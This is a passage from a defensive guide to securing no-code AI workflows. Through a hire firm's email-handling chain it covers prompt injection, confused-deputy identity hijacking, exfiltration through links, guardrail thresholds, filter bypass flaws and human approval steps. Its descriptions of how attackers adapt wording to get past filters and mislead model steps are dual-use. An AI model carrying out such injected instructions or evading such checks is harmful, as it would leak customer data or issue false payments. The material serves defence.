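The formula's estimate is close for a few tries but much too high for many, probably because the one-try figure averages very different situations. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of tries against half of all chains and never against the other half. The average is 1%, but after 200 tries an attacker has broken into about 49% of the chains, not the 87% the formula gives. The adaptive coding test shows the same pattern. If its 40 scenarios had been equally weak, a 9.26% success rate per try would have broken all of them, but nine were never broken.

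The owner can't tell from an average whether the hire firm's chain is in the weaker half. If it is, the 87% is too low, because 200 tries at 2% each have a 98% chance of at least one success. The tries may also not be independent, because the chain answers every email. An attacker can see from each reply whether a new wording had any effect and build on the ones that did. David C expects most attackers to need this kind of practice, which also gives the firm a chance to notice the failed attempts.

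An attacker can spread attempts across many firms. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that reads it. If the email has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each agent, the chance that it works at least once is 63%. Each firm's risk from that email is only one in a thousand, but the sender can repeat the mailing with new wording the next day at almost no cost.

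## Limiting what a misled step can reach

The hire firm's owner has little control over how often a stranger's email will mislead a model step, but can limit the harm by restricting the connections and outside actions available to that step. These restrictions also limit the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet and from many accidents.

### Whose authority a chain uses

When the owner connected the inbox, the customer sheet and the payment service, each one gave the platform a token, a string of characters that grants access to the account. Most services do this through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without the user's password. The token usually carries the rights of whoever logged in, so the chain acts with the owner's rights in each program, which are far broader than it needs.

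| Connection | What the chain needs | What the owner's login allows |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read new messages in the shared inbox and reply | Read, send and delete all the owner's mail, including letters from the bank |
| Spreadsheets | Change a few columns in the customer sheet | Open and edit every file, including payroll |
| Payments | Issue credits of up to $100 on existing orders | Refund any amount and see every customer's details |

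In a chain of plain model steps, most of these extra rights go unused. The builder chose the action and the spreadsheet in advance, so no email can make step B open the payroll file. The rights become dangerous when the firm gives an agent step a broad tool, such as one that searches all files, or when someone steals the token.

Borrowed logins also make the records misleading. Darinor's security blog post *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token in a customer database. If an injection makes the agent export the customer list, the log shows a legitimate export by the employee. RFC 8693, a standard from 2020, addresses this with a token that names both the person who delegated the task and the program doing it. According to Darinor, most agent software doesn't use it, and a no-code builder can't add it to someone else's app.

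The owner can get part of the benefit by creating a separate account for the chain in each program. These accounts would have access only to the shared inbox, the customer sheet and, in the payment service, the most limited role that can still issue credits. The logs would then separate the chain's work from the owner's, and the chain would keep running when an employee leaves. But extra accounts may cost a monthly fee, and some services offer only full access or none.

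### An ordinary request from the wrong person

A chain with borrowed rights can become a confused deputy even if nobody tricks its model. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into software, had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The directory also contained the billing records. A user with no rights to those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. It processed the request as usual, with its own rights, because it had no instruction to use the user's.

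In September 2026, the security company Noma reported the same fault in AI chains and named it Workflow Identity Hijacking. Alger (2026) explains in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* that the attacker sends a harmless-looking request to a support inbox, web form or shared document, rather than tricking the model. The workflow carries out the request as designed, although the sender had no right to make it. In the attack described in Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection*, an outsider emails to ask for the quarterly sales figures, and a model identifies the request. The workflow then searches an internal source, such as the finance director's mailbox, using the stored login of whoever built the workflow, and sends the answer back.

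The hire firm's chain has this fault. A stranger who writes that the machine on order 4471 is ready for collection can change the end date of somebody else's hire, and the older chain will send the driver. A customer can claim an $80 overcharge that never happened, and the chain will credit the card on the order because no step compares the claim with the record. All three model steps would read these emails correctly, and the emails contain no suspicious text for a guardrail to detect, so a guardrail, a more accurate model or a model that resisted every injection would not help.

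Noma has also published an attack that did need an injection. In Levi's *GitLost*, a stranger posted a specially worded problem report in an organisation's public GitHub project, and GitHub's AI workflow leaked data from the organisation's private projects. In both attacks, the workflow could read more than the person writing to it was entitled to see. If GitHub's workflow could have read only the public project, the injection could not have made it leak private data.

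Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust claims that most enterprises already have this flaw. His claim is hard to judge because he, like most of the executives Alger quotes, works for a company that sells identity and access products. However, the audit he suggests is easy to try. For each chain, the owner finds the least trusted person who can put text into it and assesses the chain as if that person were hostile. The hire firm's map already shows that, for its chain, this is anyone with an email address.

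The direct remedy is to check what the requester is allowed to do before the chain acts. For a furniture shop's chatbot, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for the customer's login details before starting a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. The hire firm could look up the sender's address in its records and refuse to act on an order that belongs to someone else.

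An email address is weak proof of identity, though, because a sender can forge it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes a flaw found in October 2025 in the AI platform of ServiceNow, a maker of business software. The platform accepted an email address and a fixed secret built into the software as proof of identity, so an attacker who knew only someone's address could act as that person, even an administrator. Before making an important change, the hire firm could send a confirmation link to the phone number on the order, although some customers will ignore the link and ring the office.

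### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for the risk of data theft: whether a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Adversa AI noted this combination in Zapier's default configuration. With all three, an attacker can tell the model to fetch the data and pass it on. The model can do this without sending an obvious message, by loading an image from a web address or offering a link to click, because the address itself can contain stolen data.

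Software makers usually fix such holes by blocking the route through which data can leave, but they can't do this for tools that customers combine themselves. Willison therefore advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. His advice applies even to people using products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is not good enough in web security.

To answer a question about an order, the hire firm's chain has to put details from the order record into step C's prompt. Step C then has all three parts of the trifecta. If the chain looks up the record by the order number that step B returned, a stranger can choose whose details go into the prompt by typing a different number.

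Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers leaks of private data and also harms the trifecta doesn't cover, such as a false credit or a wrong end date, where no private data leaves the firm. Under the rule, an agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside world. If the task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must validate what the agent does.

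The hire firm's chain has all three, so the owner has to give one up or add supervision. Giving up untrusted input would mean not reading customers' email. Without private data, the chain could still answer questions about prices, opening hours and delivery areas unsupervised, using a public price list. Without outside actions, it could write drafts for staff to send.

The owner can make different choices for different kinds of message and have step A send each one to the right branch. But a sender can manipulate step A, so each branch has to be safe for any message that reaches it, including one that belongs in another branch.

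Applying the rule to one chain at a time can hide a problem, because the Friday reminder chain takes in untrusted input from the customer sheet. Two properties can also be enough to cause some harm. A step with no private data can still email the sender a promise of a month's free hire, which the sender can then publish. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this a "screenshot attack".

### Narrower actions

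A chain is easier to secure if no step needs both private data and outside messages. Morey Haber, another executive Alger quotes, says a workflow that can both pull sensitive data and answer strangers is a data leak with a helpful front end. He recommends separating reading from sending. At the hire firm, this means the step that writes free-form text receives no customer records, and the step that sends customer details includes no model-written text.

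The owner has to restrict the email action itself, even if every other program is blocked. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a confined system may still send email, an injected prompt can put stolen data in a plausible message. The owner can limit the chain to sending order details to the address on the order, with no copies to anyone else, no images, and no links except those the owner typed in. A forged message then triggers a reply to the real customer, who may well ask about it. This is less convenient for customers who write from a second address or ask the firm to copy in a site manager, because staff have to answer them.

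The model also shouldn't determine which records it can reach. If a fixed step finds the orders that belong to the sender's address and step B can choose only among those, typing someone else's order number won't open their record.

Restricting which fields a step can write to addresses the fault that let Tenable's researchers set the price of a trip to zero. An action that updates a whole row lets the model's output change every column the builder has mapped, and an agent may be able to fill in the rest. The hire firm could let step B write only to a new column called "requested end date". The actual end date would change when the yard records a return or the customer confirms a collection through the link sent to the phone number on the order. If the customer is slow to confirm, the driver may set out later than before.

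The chain needs a limit on total credits over time as well as on each run. The $100 filter caps each credit, but a dishonest customer can start a new run with every email and would get $20,000 from 200 successful emails. A fixed step can enforce a limit of one credit per order. Suppose genuine credits come to about $600 a week. If the payment service lets the chain pay from a separate balance, which the owner tops up to $800 each Monday, the chain can't pay out more than $800 before the next top-up, even if it is tricked. In an unusually busy week, some customers will have to wait for their money.

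If the payment service has its own limit, that limit is more reliable than a total the chain keeps in a spreadsheet. Two runs that start at the same moment can both read the old total and both issue a credit.

### Patterns that a no-code builder can copy

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns that enforce this to different degrees, and each makes a system less general. In 2025 they thought it unlikely that a general-purpose agent could offer reliable guarantees with the language models of the time. Newer models resist attacks better, but they still offer no guarantee.

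The action-selector pattern is the strictest and the easiest to build. The model turns a request into a choice from a fixed list of actions and never receives what the action returns. A chatbot's list might have three actions, including sending customers a link to their last order and directing them to the page for changing a password. Step A already works this way. The owner could also attach a prewritten reply to each label, with blanks that the chain fills in from the order record.

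An attacker could then cause only a wrong choice from the list. Step A would also make wrong choices for honest customers. At its 3% error rate, about 18 people a month would get the answer to a question they hadn't asked. The greater drawback is that the chain can't handle a request that fits no label, so staff have to.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another action, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

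A chain of plain model steps already has this protection, because the builder fixed its actions before the first email arrived. The hire firm would lose it by replacing steps A, B and C with an agent that chooses its tools after reading the email. The fixed order doesn't protect the values that pass between the steps.

The map-reduce pattern keeps one bad document from affecting the others. A separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, and a later step combines the answers. This would suit the Friday chain, which currently puts every customer's notes into one prompt. A loop could instead make one call per customer to check only whether the note mentions a different return date, and a fixed step would use the yes or no answer to choose between two prewritten reminders. An injected note could then cause the wrong reminder to be sent only to the customer who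 wrote it. But a model that sees one row at a time can't detect that two customers expect the same machine on Monday.

Another pattern, the dual LLM, divides the work between a privileged model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into named placeholders, which the privileged model can move around without seeing their contents. Mapping does much the same on a no-code platform. If step B extracts a delivery address, the builder can map it straight into the driver's text message without putting it in another model's prompt. This keeps any instructions hidden in the address from reaching another model, though the driver might still receive a false address.

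Context minimisation removes text from later prompts once the chain no longer needs it. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's message, and then has the model write the answer. In the hire firm's chain, step C could write from step A's label and the order record without seeing the email. Replacing the email with a free-text summary would remove this protection, because the summary could repeat instructions from the email.

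This protection reduces accuracy. If step C corrects a third of step B's mistakes by rereading the email, as in the earlier estimate, removing its access to the email would raise wrong replies from about 32 a month to about 41. The owner has to weigh about nine more ordinary mistakes a month against closing one route for an attacker.

### Tracking where each value came from

In the remaining pattern, a model writes a short program to carry out the whole task. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known version, and it addresses false values inside permitted actions, which the other patterns do not. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, a privileged model reads only the trusted user's request and writes the program. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and documents. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with where it came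 from and who may read it. Before each action, a fixed rule applied to these labels determines whether the action is allowed.

Suppose someone asks such an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the chat can't change the task but can supply a false address. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the chat, so a rule that forbids sending messages to untrusted addresses blocks the message.

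No-code platforms generally don't attach such labels, but the owner can add simple ones by hand. A field name such as "amount_from_email" shows everyone who edits the chain that an outsider controls the value. Any value calculated from it should have the same warning, just as *CaMeLoT* gives each result the status of its least trusted input. The owner can then check whether any field in each outside action on the map comes from an email.

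One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. The hire firm's credit breaks this rule because step B reads the amount from the customer's message. A fixed step could instead calculate the amount from the yard's return date and the daily rate. For the generator, that is two days at $40, or $80. The customer's email would then only prompt the chain to check the records. Staff would handle complaints that the records can't settle, such as a pump that arrived broken.

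*CaMeLoT* also checks a program against rules before it runs, including rules about the whole sequence of steps. One such rule could require that every ticket the program opens is eventually closed. The check is conservative about loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. The owner can apply the same idea by following each branch of the chain to its end and making sure it finishes in a reply or a message to staff.

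Neither system can verify that a permitted value is true. If the yard records the wrong machine as returned, the chain will make the payment based on a false date from a trusted source.

### The hire firm's chain before and after

The owner can combine these rules without new software. In the redrawn chain, step C answers general questions from the public price list and receives no customer records. Questions about an order get a prewritten reply. Step B still picks the order and the requested date, but no longer supplies an amount.

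| Outside action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a general question | email → step C → sender | email → step C with the price list → sender |
| Reply about an order | email and step B's order number → step C → sender | step A's label → ready-written reply with details of the sender's own order → address on the order |
| Change to the customer sheet | email → step B → end date | email → step B → requested date → yard's record or customer's confirmation → end date |
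| Credit | step B's amount → $100 filter → card on the order | yard's return date and daily rate → $100 filter → one credit per order, within the weekly balance → card on the order |
| Text to the driver | any new end date → text | confirmed end date → text |

The changes would also have stopped the mistaken credit on order 4417 and sent the message to staff, because the yard had recorded no return.

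Suppose 240 of the 600 monthly messages are general questions, 300 fit a ready-written reply and 60 fit none. Answering those 60 at five minutes each takes staff five hours a month. Another drawback is that a ready-written reply can't respond to the tone of an angry message or answer a second question in the same email.

Several attacks remain possible. A person who has broken into a customer's mailbox can get answers about that customer's orders. A stranger can still get step C to write a foolish promise, although the promise can't contain another customer's data. Someone could also flood the inbox until staff stop reading the messages the chain passes to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

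### The platform as a store of keys

All these limits apply only to what the chain itself does. A thief who copies the chain's access tokens can use them directly, bypassing its filters and prewritten replies. The platform stores the tokens for every chain the firm has ever built, so it is a more valuable target than any single chain.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how this happened in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft Drift, a marketing platform that connects an AI chat agent to services such as Salesforce and Google Workspace. Attackers used OAuth tokens issued months earlier to get into more than 700 organisations. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported in November that hackers were also stealing AI access tokens to use models through other people's accounts. The hire firm's model bill is about 72 cents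 a month, so a $10 spending limit at the AI company would hardly inconvenience it and would make a stolen AI token nearly worthless.

Sharing a chain can also expose its credentials. Shinobi Security's *You shared your chat so I read your email* describes a helpdesk chatbot that an IT department connects to its shared mailbox and publishes on the company's internal website. Flaws in the platform let anyone who could open the page get a working token for the mailbox without logging in. Patches now exist for those flaws, but a token limited to one calendar would have allowed much less damage than one for the whole mailbox.

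Businesses that run a platform on their own server have to deal with such flaws themselves. The CVE catalogue, a public register of known software flaws, lists two serious ones in n8n. CVE-2025-68613 let anyone whose account could edit workflows run code on the server. CVE-2026-21858 let people without an account read files on the server through certain workflows that start from a web form. n8n had fixed both by the end of 2025, the second in version 1.121.0, but a server installed in October 2025 and never updated would still have them.

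The web form flaw is more worrying for a firm like this because the firm wants strangers to use its forms. A server that runs n8n also commonly holds both the encrypted credentials for the services it connects to and the key that decrypts them, so an attacker who can read its files may be able to get into those services too.

Langflow and Flowise, two visual tools for building chains and agents around language models, have had similar problems. In Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 let attackers run code on the server without logging in, until version 1.3.0 fixed it. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. In Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 also let attackers run code on the server, until version 3.0.6 fixed it.

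Self-hosting keeps the firm's data on its own machine, but the firm must then do work that a hosted service would do. Someone has to follow the security notices and install urgent updates within days, even during holidays. The editor should be reachable only from the office or through a private connection, though the web forms must be public. The server needs backups, and the decryption key needs a separate backup because a restored database is of little use without the key. For a twelve-person firm with no IT staff, a hosted platform is usually safer because the provider installs the updates, but the firm then shares the risk of a break-in at a company that holds thousands of customers' keys.

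On either kind of platform, the owner can reduce what a thief would find by removing connections that no chain uses. Deleting a chain usually leaves its connection in place, and deleting the connection on the platform may not cancel the token, so the owner should also revoke the platform's access in the security settings of the email, spreadsheet and payment accounts.

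## Setting the platform's safeguards

The owner has built most of these protections from ordinary steps and account settings. The platforms also offer ready-made safeguards, most of which are off by default. Some inspect the text that enters or leaves a model step, some restrict which apps a chain may use, and some check an agent's action just before it happens.

### What each platform offers

The table shows the main safeguards as of late 2026.

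| Platform | Safeguard | On by default? | Plan or other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Guardrails node, which filters text | No | No plan limit stated; some checks need a connected model |
| n8n | Policies on nodes and credentials | No | Enterprise |
| Zapier | AI Guardrails, which scans text | No | All plans, free |
| Zapier | List of allowed apps | Yes, for Enterprise accounts created since October 5, 2026 | Enterprise |
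| Zapier | Pause after 75 tasks in one AI step | Yes | Part of AI by Zapier |
| Make | Guardrail sentences in an agent's instructions | No | Part of Make's agents |
| Make | Custom staff roles | No | Enterprise |
| Copilot Studio | Filter against prompt injection | Yes | Part of custom agents |
| Copilot Studio | Outside check before each tool call | No | A Power Platform administrator |
| Power Automate and Copilot Studio | Data policies on connectors | No | A Power Platform administrator |

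Make has no obvious equivalent to the filters that n8n and Zapier offer, and it listed no such module among its releases between January and mid-November 2026. Make uses the term "guardrail" for a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as one telling it not to share sensitive information. The company warns that agents may ignore or misinterpret these sentences.

Make's *Security considerations*, a training unit from May 2026, supplies guardrail texts to paste in. One tells the agent to verify that a request comes from an authenticated user before it changes any data. An agent can't verify this from an email's text, so the chain has to check the sender's identity first and give the agent the result. A Make customer who wants a real filter can use a plain AI module to score each message and a fixed filter to check the score.

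### Restricting apps and connectors

Limits on apps are mainly for firms where many people build chains. Zapier's *Configure app access settings for your Enterprise account* explains how an administrator can list the apps that staff may use, then prohibit particular triggers and actions within each app. Staff can still connect a prohibited app and create test records in it, but they can't publish a chain that uses it. They can also get around the list with API by Zapier, a general tool for calling other services, unless the administrator restricts that tool separately.

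n8n's rules cover individual nodes. n8n's *Changelog* describes how an administrator can deny a node across the whole installation, allow it, or leave the decision to each project. n8n applies these rules when someone saves, publishes or runs a workflow, and also when an agent uses a tool. The new settings page that lists installed nodes, which is still in preview, can also block the node that acts in Slack while still allowing Slack messages to start a workflow. Blocking a node that existing workflows use makes their runs fail, so the administrator should look at the number of affected workflows first.

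A firm that runs n8n on its own server has a simpler option, a setting called NODES_EXCLUDE that switches off chosen nodes. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in n8n Platform* recommends using it to disable nodes with known flaws when the firm can't update immediately. According to a reply in the forum thread *Enable enterprise control over node usage with governance policies*, the setting doesn't cover integrations that exist only as a stored login for the general web request node.

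Microsoft's data policies also let an administrator sort connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups, and a flow can't combine a business connector with a non-business one. This could stop an employee from copying the customer sheet to a personal file-sharing account. But the hire firm's chain needs its email and its customer sheet in the same group, and an attacker would use those same two connections to get customer data out.

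None of these limits would have stopped the credit on order 4417, because the firm needs every app in that run. They are more useful for preventing someone from later adding a payment tool to an agent step. A twelve-person firm without an Enterprise plan can get much of the same benefit by giving the chain its own accounts with limited permissions and letting only one or two people edit it.

### How a guardrail reaches its verdict

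The builder gives n8n's Guardrails node some text, such as the body of an email, and selects the checks to run. n8n's *Guardrails* describes two operations. "Check Text for Violations" sends the text down a Pass or Fail branch. "Sanitize Text" replaces whatever the checks detect with placeholders and lets the text continue.

Some checks match patterns and need no model. The node can look for card numbers, which have a recognisable length and structure, and access keys, many of which begin with known characters. It can also look for a list of forbidden words or any pattern the builder writes. Another check blocks every web address except those on a list, which would enforce the owner's rule that replies may contain only approved links. Pattern checks miss anything that doesn't fit the pattern, such as a card number that a customer spells out in words.

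Other checks use a language model, including those for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and for text outside the business's normal topics. The node puts the email into a prompt that describes what to look for. The connected model returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the node compares it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, an email that scores 0.85 goes to the Fail branch. The score isn't a true probability, so the owner can't assume that 85% of emails with this score are attacks.

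None of n8n's built-in checks is specifically for prompt injection. The jailbreak check comes closest, but an email with an instruction for step B to return $100 may not look like an attempt to break safety rules. The builder can write a custom check for instructions in the email that are addressed to an AI system. Zapier's tool already has a prompt injection check.

The threshold setting is easy to misread. n8n defines it as the confidence required to flag a message, so a higher threshold should flag fewer messages, which most people would call more lenient. But n8n also describes a higher threshold as stricter. Langflow's *Guardrails* describes lower values as stricter in its older filter. The owner can check which way the threshold works by running a borderline message through the node at 0.3 and again at 0.9.

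Zapier uses Amazon's services to screen text. Trained classifiers detect personal data and tone and return confidence scores, while Amazon Bedrock detects prompt attacks. The personal data check supports only English and Spanish. Screening doesn't remove the original text from the platform. Zapier keeps it in its logs for seven days and in the run history for 29 to 69 days, so card numbers that a chain removes before the model step remain in both.

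### Before the model, after it, or both

A filter before the model can block injected instructions. At the hire firm, it would have to come before step A, because the platform sends the same email to all three model steps. A filter after the model checks its output, so it can catch an insult or an unapproved link whatever the cause. Zapier's set-up instructions put the guardrail after the AI step, but Zapier also suggests using it to screen outside text before a model receives it.

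Sarvia's n8n template, *Production AI Playbook*, checks the input for jailbreaks and personal data, then the output for sexual content and secret keys. The hire firm would need to change the personal data check, since nearly every honest customer signs an email with a name and a phone number. The owner could limit it to card numbers.

The blog bigmike.help recommends running the pattern checks first, because model checks become a noticeable expense at thousands of messages a day. At 600 messages a month, one model check before step A and another after step C would add less than 50 cents at Haiku 5.5 prices. The added delay hardly matters for email.

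Neither a filter placed after an agent step nor an output format can stop the agent's actions, because both apply after the agent has acted. Zapier also lets the builder give an agent the guardrail as a tool, with instructions on when to use it. The agent then decides whether to run the check, and an injected instruction could make it skip the check. Making the guardrail a separate step before the agent avoids this problem because that step runs every time.

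The filter checks only the text that passes through it. Delivery notes from the web form reach the Friday reminder chain through the customer sheet, so a filter on the inbox would never check them, and the reminder chain needs its own filter.

### Flagged messages and failed checks

In n8n, a flagged message goes no further if the builder connects nothing to the Fail branch. The run normally counts as successful because no step produced an error. If the filter wrongly flagged 3% of messages, about 18 customers a month would get no answer and the owner would see no error. The Guardrails node in Langdock, another AI platform, makes the whole workflow fail when a score exceeds the threshold, which at least makes the problem visible.

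The owner should connect the Fail branch to a staff inbox and send the customer the usual acknowledgement. That message shouldn't mention the filter, because an attacker could use the information to test new wording.

Zapier's tool can have the opposite problem. *AI Guardrails* (Spector, 2026) explains that the builder chooses whether a detection stops the chain. If "Throw Error" is set to False, the chain continues whatever the guardrail finds, and the result only appears in the step's output. The builder then has to add a filter or a set of paths that uses the result. Otherwise, Zapier would record a detected injection in the run history and still send the reply.

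The check can also break, for instance when the model service is down. Langflow's newer rule-based checks block the text by default when this happens. They also return an error if a text is too long for the model check, instead of checking only the beginning. In n8n, a setting that lets the run continue after an error could send an unscreened email to step A. The hire firm would be safer holding messages for staff until the check works again, and most customers can wait an hour for a reply.

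### False alarms among 600 messages

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports tests of a guardrail designed like n8n's, in which a model returns a score and software compares it with a threshold. OpenAI used 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, at a setting that caught 90% of the attacks, 96.8% of the alarms were correct.

That result depends on the even split. OpenAI's figures imply 1,800 correct alarms and about 60 false ones among 2,000 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 3%. Attacks make up a far smaller share of the messages in an office inbox. Suppose the hire firm receives three a month, or 36 among 7,200 messages a year. The middle row of the table uses the rates from OpenAI's test, and the other two rows use invented rates to show the trade-off.

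| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Honest messages flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 11 | 36 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 32 | 4 | 215 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 2 | 573 | 6% |

At the middle setting, about seven in eight of the filter's alarms are false, even though it was right 96.8% of the time in the test. If r is the share of messages that are attacks, c the share of attacks the filter catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is rc / (rc + f(1 − r)). When r is 0.5% and c is 90%, most alarms are false unless f is below about 0.45%.

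Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches two more attacks a year and adds 358 false alarms. At five minutes each, those alarms take staff about 30 hours.

The threshold may not allow such gradual adjustments. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1 mini had the same precision (the share of alarms that were correct) when required to catch 80% or 90% of attacks. At 95%, precision fell to 50%, which is what a filter would get by flagging everything. The model probably returned only a few different scores, so moving the threshold often had no effect and then had a large one. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 caught nearly all attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations, whereas GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged about 18% when set to catch 90% of attacks.

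An attack that the filter misses succeeds only if the model step follows the injected instructions. If it follows 1% of them, 36 attacks a year would lead to about one success every three years without a filter. Catching 90% of the attacks would reduce this to about one every 28 years, provided the filter and the model step don't tend to fail on the same emails, which they may well do if both use the same model. With credits capped at $100, the filter would save about $32 a year and take staff about 20 hours of checking alarms.

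Screening the whole inbox at 0.7 is therefore not worthwhile for this firm. In the redrawn chain, injected text can do the most damage in step C's free-form answers to general questions, where a foolish promise could cost far more than $100. Filtering only those 240 messages a month would cut false alarms from about 18 a month to about seven, or to about one at the 0.9 setting in the table.

### Tests of the filters

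OpenAI tested its own guardrail under conditions unlike those of an office inbox. The attacks came from public collections and ran over several turns of conversation. A language model wrote the harmless conversations, which may be easier to classify than real customers' emails. The models in the test are also no longer current. The results are therefore better evidence of how such filters behave than of how many attacks one would catch at the hire firm.

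There is little independent evidence on the platforms' own filters, and it is not very encouraging. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* states that, in outside research, Copilot Studio's filters and data policies detected data theft but didn't block it. This is weak support for a strong claim, because Adversa AI is summarising other people's work. Tenable also got its free trip from a Copilot Studio agent, though Microsoft may have improved its protection since then.

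A filter can itself have flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-56349 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that specially written input could bypass the default instructions of n8n's Guardrail node. OSV's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* (2026), an advisory from February, rates the severity as low or medium, depending on the scoring system, and lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. A firm that hosts an older version itself may have a filter that looks active but is easy to bypass.

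Research has found that attackers who keep adapting their wording can usually get past filters of this kind. Zapier also warns that its guardrails can miss new attack techniques and unusual formatting.

The owner can measure the false-alarm rate directly. A public template from n8n runs a spreadsheet of messages through the guardrails and returns a verdict and a score for each one. If the filter flags 18 of last month's 600 emails, all of which the owner has confirmed are genuine, the false-alarm rate is about 3%. The share of attacks the filter catches is harder to measure, because any collection of known attacks leaves out the ones nobody has tried yet.

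### Checks at the moment of action

A filter on an email can't determine what an agent will do several steps later. Microsoft (2026) compares an agent's abilities to running code, since each tool it uses can read data, send email or start another workflow. Copilot Studio can therefore ask an outside service to approve each tool call before the agent makes it.

The agent sends the service the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools, the tool it is about to call, the values it will enter and its reason for choosing that tool. The service returns "allow" or "block". If it blocks the call, the agent stops and the user gets a notice. Microsoft lets a business use Defender (its own security product), another company's service or one the business has built.

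By default, the agent goes ahead if the service doesn't answer within one second, but an administrator can choose to block the request instead. The default matters for a business that builds its own check, because even the fastest model in OpenAI's guardrail test typically took about 1.5 seconds. An answer that slow would usually arrive after the agent had acted.

Setting up the Defender version involves a security administrator and a Power Platform administrator, and Microsoft's *Enable Defender real-time agent protection during runtime* rates the work as medium effort. The administrators also need to connect Microsoft 365 to Defender. Without that connection, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but shows no alerts in its portal, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*.

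The check applies only to agents that use generative orchestration, in which the model chooses the tools. It wouldn't apply to a Power Automate flow built like the hire firm's original chain, with plain prompts and fixed actions. On Zapier, the nearest equivalents are the 75-task pause and the option to require approval for a tool. Make suggests giving the agent a tool that sends its draft to a person, along with instructions to use it, so this protection depends on the agent following them.

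### Requests that look harmless

Text filters can't prevent Workflow Identity Hijacking, because the wording of the request is harmless. A customer and a stranger can send identical emails saying that the machine on order 4471 is ready for collection. A filter gives both emails the same score, so any threshold that blocks the stranger's email also blocks the customer's.

In one example from Make's training unit, a visitor asks a support agent for a list of all customers and their email addresses, and the agent provides it because nobody restricted the tool. In another, someone types a different customer's email address and gets that person's order history.

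A third example involves no attacker. A chatbot identifies each conversation by the customer's name, so two people called John Doe share one history. When the second asks what issues he has reported, the chatbot gives him the first man's bank details. Make recommends generating a unique number for each conversation and taking the customer's identity from a login. A filter for personal data might catch the bank details in the reply, but it couldn't check whether they belonged to the person asking.

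An action-time check has more information because it can receive the user's identity as well as the proposed action. For an emailed request, though, that identity may be only a forged address, so the hire firm still needs to confirm important changes using the phone number on the order.

Filters are still worth using for other threats. Mass mailings often reuse known wording, which filters recognise well. A filter on replies also catches some faults that narrow permissions can't prevent, such as an abusive sentence in an answer about opening hours. Akkawi (2026), in *How to build safe and trustworthy AI agents with Zapier*, recommends combining filters with limited permissions so that an injection that gets past the filters can do little damage.

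A filter can also reveal an attacker who is still testing attacks. If it catches only half of all attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it misses five in a row is about 3%. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the true chance is probably higher, but several alarms from one sender in a week would still be a good reason to investigate. This works only if the Fail branch records the sender and time of each flagged message and someone at the firm reads that record.

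## Deciding where a person must approve

Someone at the hire firm can phone the yard to check whether a customer really returned a generator early, which no filter can do. An approval step gives that person a chance to check by pausing the run until they accept, change or reject its next action. The firm has no such step, and under 3% of the n8n templates in Tang and colleagues' sample have one before an outside action. Approvals take staff time and reviewers miss many errors, so the owner has to choose which actions need approval.

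### Harm, reversibility and frequency

An approval is worth its cost if e × c × h > t, where e is the share of actions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer notices, h is the harm that remains after the firm has corrected what it can, and t is the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose one approval takes three minutes, costs $1 in wages and catches half of all errors. The table uses the hire firm's error rates and costs from earlier, and an assumed 60 emails a month that lead to a new end date.

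| Outside action | Share wrong | Harm from each | Saved per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 6.8% | $4 | $0.14 |
| Ordinary change to the customer sheet | 4.5% | $3 | $0.07 |
| Credit | 5% | $50 | $1.25 |
| End date that sends the driver | 5% | $120 | $3.00 |
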